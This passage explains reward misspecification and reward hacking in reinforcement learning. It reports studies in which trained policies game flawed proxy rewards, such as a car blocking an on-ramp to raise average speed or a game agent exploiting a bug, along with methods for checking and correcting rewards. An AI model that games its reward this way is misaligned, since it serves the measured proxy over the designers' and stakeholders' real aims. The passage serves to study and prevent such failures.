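Aims also sometimes support each other. In the smaller of Wolgast and Nieße's two power-grid problems, cheaper solutions tended to have smaller violations. A designer can look for this pattern, but it may not hold when conditions change. Keeping a lake low before a storm protects both the shore and the dam, but in a drought it only leaves farmers short of water.

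Skalse and colleagues prove only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true return, but they do so without assuming scarce resources or diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use stronger assumptions to prove that harm actually occurs. Neither result gives the size of the loss, so experiments are needed to measure it for a particular reservoir after a particular amount of training.

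### The misspecification experiments of 2022

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained policies on each proxy. In the first task, the policy controlled a few cars on a road shared with simulated human drivers. In the second, it chose among five levels of pandemic restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks were controlling an insulin pump for a patient with type 1 diabetes and flying a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

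They measured a policy's capability mainly by the size of its neural networks. They varied the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and recorded both rewards. The table shows what they concluded about each proxy as the networks grew.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
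| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
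| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with an error of scope. This suggests that measuring the wrong thing is worse than weighting the right things badly. But Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand, and a large enough weighting error could presumably do as much harm as any other error.

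The clearest case is a motorway with an on-ramp, where the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the controlled car, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed but meant that its passengers never got to work. For example, if 20 cars on the motorway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let one car in, all 21 average 27. If the car stays on the ramp, 20 cars travel at 30 and one at zero, for an average of 28.6.

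In four cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. On the motorway, it happened when the learned policy switched from merging to blocking the ramp. A designer who tested only the smaller networks and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted the transition.

The experiments also varied other measures of capability. In the traffic task, rounding the controlled car's acceleration to finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic task, more testing gave the policy better information, and again the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell slightly.

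Pan and colleagues also found harm from longer training that the table does not show. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement caused no trouble as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. So a proxy that seems safe when optimisation increases in one way can still fail when it increases in another.

The proxy with the shooting penalty was harmless for a different reason. It rewarded staying alive and avoiding shots, while the true reward was the game's score. Policies with larger networks shot less but flew so much further that they earned more points from checkpoints. (Some also exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, which raised the proxy without any flying.)

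### Whose objective is the true one?

Whether two of the five harmful cases count as harmful depends heavily on what one takes the true objective to be. In the pandemic task, policies with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible illness may cause unrest, but a health minister might consider it an excellent policy.

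In the glucose task, the proxy was the Kovatchev risk function and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Policies with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented, which means the policies used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit avoided. Health and money conflict here, but many patients would call the healthier treatment a success.

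Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, using the patient's health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. The same simulator therefore provides examples of reward hacking in opposite directions. In their 2026 work on specifying rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid relying on a single true reward by using two for each of the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks.

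No simulator supplies the true reward for a real reservoir, and farmers and residents may disagree about what it is. The same policy can so look like reward hacking to one group and good management to another. Calling such a policy a technical error would settle a political dispute in favour of whoever defined the "true" objective.

### Later results in the same environments

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much harm the proxies could do compared with a plausible existing policy. Their reference policies imitated a standard model of human driving, a PID controller for insulin, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies for the pandemic. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Values closer to zero are better.

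| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy reward gave a much worse result than the reference policy in every task. The same training method beat the reference policy when it had the true reward (last column), so the losses come mainly from the proxy reward, not from a weak training method.

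These figures show that a proxy can correlate with the true reward under the existing policy, and that optimising it can still produce a far worse policy. They don't measure how often reward hacking occurs in ordinary projects. Laidlaw and colleagues chose tasks already known for reward hacking and tuned the training settings to produce it, because they wanted to test ways of preventing it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) point out that a proxy reward can produce a very poor policy even when correcting it on only a few transitions (moves from one state to the next) would restore the best behaviour. They trace many cases to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up or which actions will earn the most. In both situations, the formula gives too much reward to behaviour the designer did not expect, and observing a trained policy can then help the designer locate the error.

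## Checking and correcting a reward

A designer can find some faults in a reward before any training by working out which outcomes the formula scores as equal and asking stakeholders whether they agree. In the reservoir reward, −x² − 25y² − 20b, a week with the lake 1 unit above the flood mark has a penalty of 25, the same as one week with the farmers 5 units short or 25 weeks with them 1 unit short. A week with the lake 2 units above the mark has a penalty of 100, the same as a week in which the farmers get no water. A dry riverbed has a penalty of 20, slightly less than 1 unit of flooding.

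People can judge these trade-offs without knowing what a penalty weight is. If residents and farmers agree that 25 slightly short weeks are better than one week of flooding, the weight of 25 is too low. If the two groups disagree, no single weight will satisfy both, but they can still debate floods and harvests before an engineer chooses the weight.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues turned questions like these into eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the publications closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. The table lists the checks with an invented reservoir example for each. Failing any of the top four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the bottom four is a warning.

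| Check | What to look for | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, instead of for the outcomes | A weekly bonus for stored water |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that people clearly rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | A week that floods 200 homes scores above three weeks that flood none |
| Risk tolerance | Gambles that score well but that people would refuse | Keeping the lake full despite a 3% chance of a flood |
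| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises a trained policy's score | Letting the lake rise to earn points for lowering it |
| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that the formula leaves out | Navigation and tourism |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for a high lake and for flood damage |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until a trained policy looks good | Raising the flood weight after one bad training run |
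| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | An unrecorded switch from weekly to daily steps |

To check for a loophole, the designer takes a run with the suspicious behaviour, removes that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the returns of the two runs. If the worse run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

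*Reward shaping* means adding rewards that guide learning, and at least 13 of the 19 publications used it. One included a penalty for changing lanes, even though a car may need to change lanes to avoid another that swerves. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a clear statement of which terms were guidance and which were the real aim.

Safe ways to shape a reward exist. The best known uses a *potential*, a number Φ that the designer attaches to each state, and adds this to the reward at every step:

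γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over an endless run, each state's potential is added once and subtracted once, except for the first state's, which is only subtracted, leaving −Φ(first state). Every policy that starts from the same state therefore loses the same amount. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of shaping always preserves the ranking of policies with the same starting conditions, but can change it otherwise.

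The weekly storage bonus of 0.2 per unit, which earlier led a policy to hoard water, becomes harmless in this form. With a potential of 0.2 per unit stored, the policy gains about 0.2 when a unit enters the lake and loses 0.2 when the unit leaves, and it earns nothing for keeping the unit there. (If the run has a fixed end, the designer also has to set the final potential to zero, or the policy will gain by finishing with a full lake.)

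### How much risk a reward accepts

Suppose a storm may be coming. Releasing water now rules out a flood but leaves the farmers 2 units short later, which guarantees a score of −4. Keeping the water scores 0 if the storm misses and −100 if it hits and raises the lake 2 units above the mark.

If the storm hits with probability q, keeping the water has an expected score of

(1 − q) × G_success + q × G_failure

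where G is the return in each case. Setting this equal to the return of the safe course and solving for q gives

q = (G_success − G_safe) / (G_success − G_failure)

Here the *indifference point*, the probability of failure at which both courses have the same expected reward, is q = 4/100, or 4%. A policy that maximises this reward will keep the lake full whenever the chance of a flood is below 4%. If the manager faced a risk just under that level once a year, the town would flood about every 25 years. Raising the flood weight from 25 to 100 lowers the indifference point to 1%. Residents can say which level of risk they would accept, though they may need help with the probabilities.

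In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car scores 10 for a successful trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for the safe option of staying parked. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked have the same expected score, is a crash probability of 10/60, or one crash for every five successful trips. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, a car that crashes every 55 kilometres scores as well on average as one that stays parked.

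Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of their ten driving rewards. Seven scored a drive that crashes halfway to its destination above staying parked, so driving scores better than parking at any crash rate. The other two scored parking above a drive that is sure to crash, but still scored driving higher when the risk was far too great. Even the strictest reward scored driving above parking at about 2,000 times the crashes per kilometre that the researchers estimated for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17.

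The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. It multiplies the age group's usual crash rate by 37, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter next to a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The calculation also adds up rewards without discounting them. This is the usual way to define a task with a fixed end, but nearly all the publications discounted rewards during training.

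An untrained policy crashes so often that, under a realistic crash penalty, its best option is to stand still, which prevents it from learning to drive. A designer might choose a small penalty for this reason, but Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also point out that no single lenient penalty solves the problem, because the penalty that deters crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the policy drives at the time. They suggest fixing the true penalty at a level people would accept, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the policy improves.

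The vehicle experiment by Yoo and colleagues supports this reply. Raising the penalty weight gradually worked much better than applying the full weight from the start. The task was much simpler than driving in traffic, but the result shows that a strict final penalty need not prevent learning.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers seem to write a reward, train a policy, dislike the result, adjust the weights and try again. Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way.

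Knox and colleagues object that the reward is supposed to define the problem, so designers should not tune it to suit one attempt at a solution. In practice, the tuned reward may also work only with the learning algorithm and training length used during tuning, and designers probably train their final policy for longer than their trial ones. Muslimani and colleagues, citing later experiments, call this dependence *reward overfitting*.

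Suppose a policy from a short training run floods the shore too often, so the designer raises the flood weight from 25 to 100. If the original weight was right and the run was just too short, the longer final run will keep the lake lower than anybody wanted. In the earlier example with errors of up to 1 unit, the safety margin under squared penalties would grow from 0.67 to 0.82. Tuning also biases comparisons between learning algorithms, since it favours whichever one the designer used while tuning.

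Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune shaping terms, because these are part of the solution and leave the problem unchanged. A designer may also revise the reward itself when a trained policy's behaviour shows something new about what people want. If a policy dries out the river and the council realises that it had never considered droughts, changing the river's penalty is a correction. A change counts as a correction if the designer could justify the new weight to somebody who had never seen the policy.

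### Learning weights from preferences

A designer can infer the weights from stakeholders' choices instead of guessing them. Suppose a council would rather have a year with 30 slightly short weeks (1 unit each) than a year with one week of flooding by 1 unit. The reward ranks the two years the same way only if the flood weight is above 30. If the council would accept the flood to avoid 50 slightly short weeks, the weight must be below 50. Asking about 40 weeks would then halve the remaining range.

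Real answers are less consistent, so many methods assume that people choose the better option with a probability that depends on how much better it is. The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

The probability is 50% when the returns are equal and 88% when the gap is 2. The program then searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. The formula is a convenient assumption about how people make mistakes, and researchers dispute how well it fits.

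Preferences can correct only the weights on terms already in the formula. For example, if the formula penalizes squared lake level, no set of preferences will make it count flooded homes instead.

Stakeholders could also write the reward themselves. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan found in *Goals vs. Rewards* that even non-experts specified and interpreted rewards as well as they did goals, although they strongly preferred goals. This comparison doesn't show that non-experts do either well enough for controlling a dam.

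### Measuring agreement with a ranking

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, measures how closely a reward agrees with a person. A *trajectory* is the record of one run. The person ranks several trajectories, or mixtures of them with stated probabilities, and the reward ranks the same ones by expected return. The coefficient then compares the rankings pair by pair:

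coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the driving example, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the four options as success, gamble, parked, crash. Most people would put parked above the gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the reward had rated the gamble and parked equally, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

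Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the compared trajectories start in the same conditions. Computing the coefficient requires no trained policy, so a designer can use it to tune a reward without overfitting to one learning algorithm.

The coefficient's main weakness is that it weights every pair equally. A ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. If the only disagreement is that the reward scores a reckless gamble above staying parked, the coefficient is (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97, which looks excellent. A designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

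Trajectories that all come from ordinary operation can't reveal a fault that appears only in unfamiliar behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, and made theirs by partly training policies on different rewards. In their small test problem, results from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with results from 1,200, but a reservoir problem spanning decades of weather may need more than 12.

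In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for a simple game about finding food and water. With only the formulas and a ranked set of 12 trajectories, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a real expert is unsure or mistaken.

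In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), users tuned rewards themselves for a landing task. Policies trained on their rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time when the users could see the coefficient and 20% when they couldn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The study also assumed that the terms it gave users could express the aim, and finding such terms is often the hardest part of designing a reward.

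### Asking about imagined outcomes

Collecting varied trajectories can be expensive or dangerous, since some of them have to be bad. In their work on specifying rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this with a method called EARS, for Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification. It works in two stages:

1. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator, discuss the task and the available measurements. They produce a short list of quantities that people might care about, the code to calculate each one, and a guess at the range of its total over a run.
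2. The program invents outcomes by picking random totals from those ranges. It repeatedly selects a pair on which the rewards that still fit the earlier answers disagree most, asks which outcome is better, and uses the answers to fit the weights.

For the reservoir, a question might compare a year with two flood weeks and no shortage to a year with no floods and a 60-unit shortage. The options in each pair differ in at most two quantities, to make the choice easier. The resulting reward is a weighted sum.

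Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on two objectives for each of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare each learned reward with the true one. They first simulated the stakeholder's answers from the true reward. With 2,000 answers that included some random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic objectives, 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose objectives, and 0.90 on the traffic objective that counts only speed. When the program used the simulator's raw measurements instead of the quantities chosen in the first stage, the glucose scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

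They then had a language model answer the questions after reading a description of the kind a careful stakeholder might write. For comparison, they had a language model write the reward directly from the same description. The table shows five of the six objectives.

| Objective | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: health, light restrictions, stability | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Glucose: health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
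| Glucose: cost of treatment | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps, smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 |

Without ties, a coefficient of 0.85 means that the two rewards agree on more than 92% of pairs, and 0.27 means that they agree on about 64%. EARS therefore did much better on glucose and health. It did worse on the traffic objective with safe gaps and smooth driving, where its ranking was little better or worse than a random one.

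The sixth objective adds a political cost to the pandemic task. With a language model's answers, EARS reached only 0.32 on it, even with a detailed description based on the true formula, and the directly written reward did worse. With simulated answers, EARS scored 0.73. The two tests used different methods to fit the weights, but the gap suggests that the language model's answers were a bigger problem than the list of quantities.

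The good scores are limited evidence that the learned rewards work. The researchers simulated answers about imagined outcomes with a model fitted to the true reward's ranking of trajectories, then used the same trajectories for scoring, which may have inflated the results based on those answers. The trajectories came from policies trained on the true reward, so they probably included few of the strange behaviours that a flawed reward would encourage. The researchers did not train a policy on the learned rewards to see whether it would behave in such ways.

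No human stakeholders took part either. People may struggle to compare impossible outcomes, such as a year in which the farmers receive more water than the river carries. A town council also won't answer 2,000 questions, so a practical version would need to ask far fewer or have a language model answer for the council.

### Training on a reward known to be imperfect

A reward that passes every check can still be wrong in situations nobody thought of. To allow for this, some methods change how training uses the reward.

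Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design* in 2017. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, the method infers the intended aim from the proxy reward and the setting the designer wrote it for. If the designer tested the reservoir reward only in wet years, when the river always had its 2 units, river penalties of 10, 20 and 40 would all have produced the same behaviour. The choice of 20 is therefore almost no evidence of how bad a dry river would be.

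In a severe drought, with the farmers 8 units short, diverting the river's water saves 28, which is worthwhile if the penalty is 20 but not if it is 40. A cautious controller that treats both penalties as possible would leave the water in the river. This approach assumes that the reward worked well in the setting the designer had in mind. Its drawback is that the controller may also avoid new situations that would have turned out well.

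#### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one, such as the present operator's. Their method, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), maximises

proxy return − λ√D

where D compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. For every combination, the program squares the new policy's share of time and divides by the trusted policy's share. D is the sum of the results, minus 1.

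If the operator keeps the lake high in 10% of weeks and a new policy does so in 40%, then D, ignoring the actions, is 0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9 − 1 = 1. If the operator had kept the lake high in only 1% of weeks, D would be about 15. The penalty is therefore largest when the new policy often visits states that the trusted policy rarely visits. Comparing how often the two policies visit each state also catches slow drift that a comparison of single actions could miss, such as the slightly smaller insulin doses that moved patients far out of the healthy range.

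The weight λ is larger when the proxy is a worse guide to the true reward. It is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two under the trusted policy, so it is zero for a perfect proxy.

#### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues went further and trained policies for the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Their guarantee follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. Scale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. Then

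true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. If the new policy's average proxy reward is P, the first part improves by rP. The remainder is unknown, but the change in behaviour limits how far it can fall, and the worst possible fall is √(D − P²). The guaranteed improvement is therefore

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

For example, if r is 0.8, a small change with P = 0.8 and D = 1 guarantees an improvement of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A larger change with P = 1 and D = 4 has a higher proxy reward, but its guarantee is 0.8 − 1.04 = −0.24, so it could be worse than the trusted policy. The worst-case method trains a policy to maximise this guarantee.

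A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, with unknown weights that can't be negative. This rules out absurd possibilities, such as a true reward that rises when a town floods.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with ORPO. The table shows average true reward (higher is better). In the tomato task, a robot waters plants, and the proxy reward adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The last row comes from training a language model, with a small scoring model as the proxy for a large one.

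| Task | Trusted policy | ORPO | Worst case | Worst case, known quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | not tested |

Both worst-case versions beat the trusted policy wherever Liu and colleagues tested them. ORPO beat it in four of the five tasks but did slightly worse than it in the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. ORPO did better than the basic worst-case method in three tasks. However, ORPO's results may overstate its performance, because its penalty weight was chosen using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have.

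The improvement lost to caution varies widely between tasks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier experiments, training on the true reward showed roughly how much improvement over the trusted policy was possible. The basic worst-case method achieved only about a tenth of that improvement in the pandemic task and almost nine tenths in glucose control, though the two sets of experiments aren't perfectly comparable.

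The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Scores are scaled so that keeping the trusted policy has a worst-case score of exactly 0. The basic worst-case policies scored −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic and −1.7 in glucose control. ORPO's scores were far lower (−19,600, −5.3 million and −27.5), but neither set of policies is guaranteed to beat the trusted one. The version with known quantities scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic against rewards built from the proxy's own quantities. Both scores fell below zero once the true reward could include a quantity missing from the proxy.

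All these guarantees depend on the correlation r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3 in the traffic task. Setting r to 0.1 or 0.7 instead gave true rewards of −1,428 and −1,399, both well below the trusted policy's −1,004. The guarantees also don't cover situations the trusted policy never encounters, such as a very low lake if the dam's operator has always avoided one.

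The worst-case calculation also shows the weights under which a trained policy would perform worst. In traffic, these weights fell mainly on the gaps between vehicles, and in the pandemic, on the severity of restrictions. A designer can ask stakeholders how much those things matter to them before anyone uses the policy.
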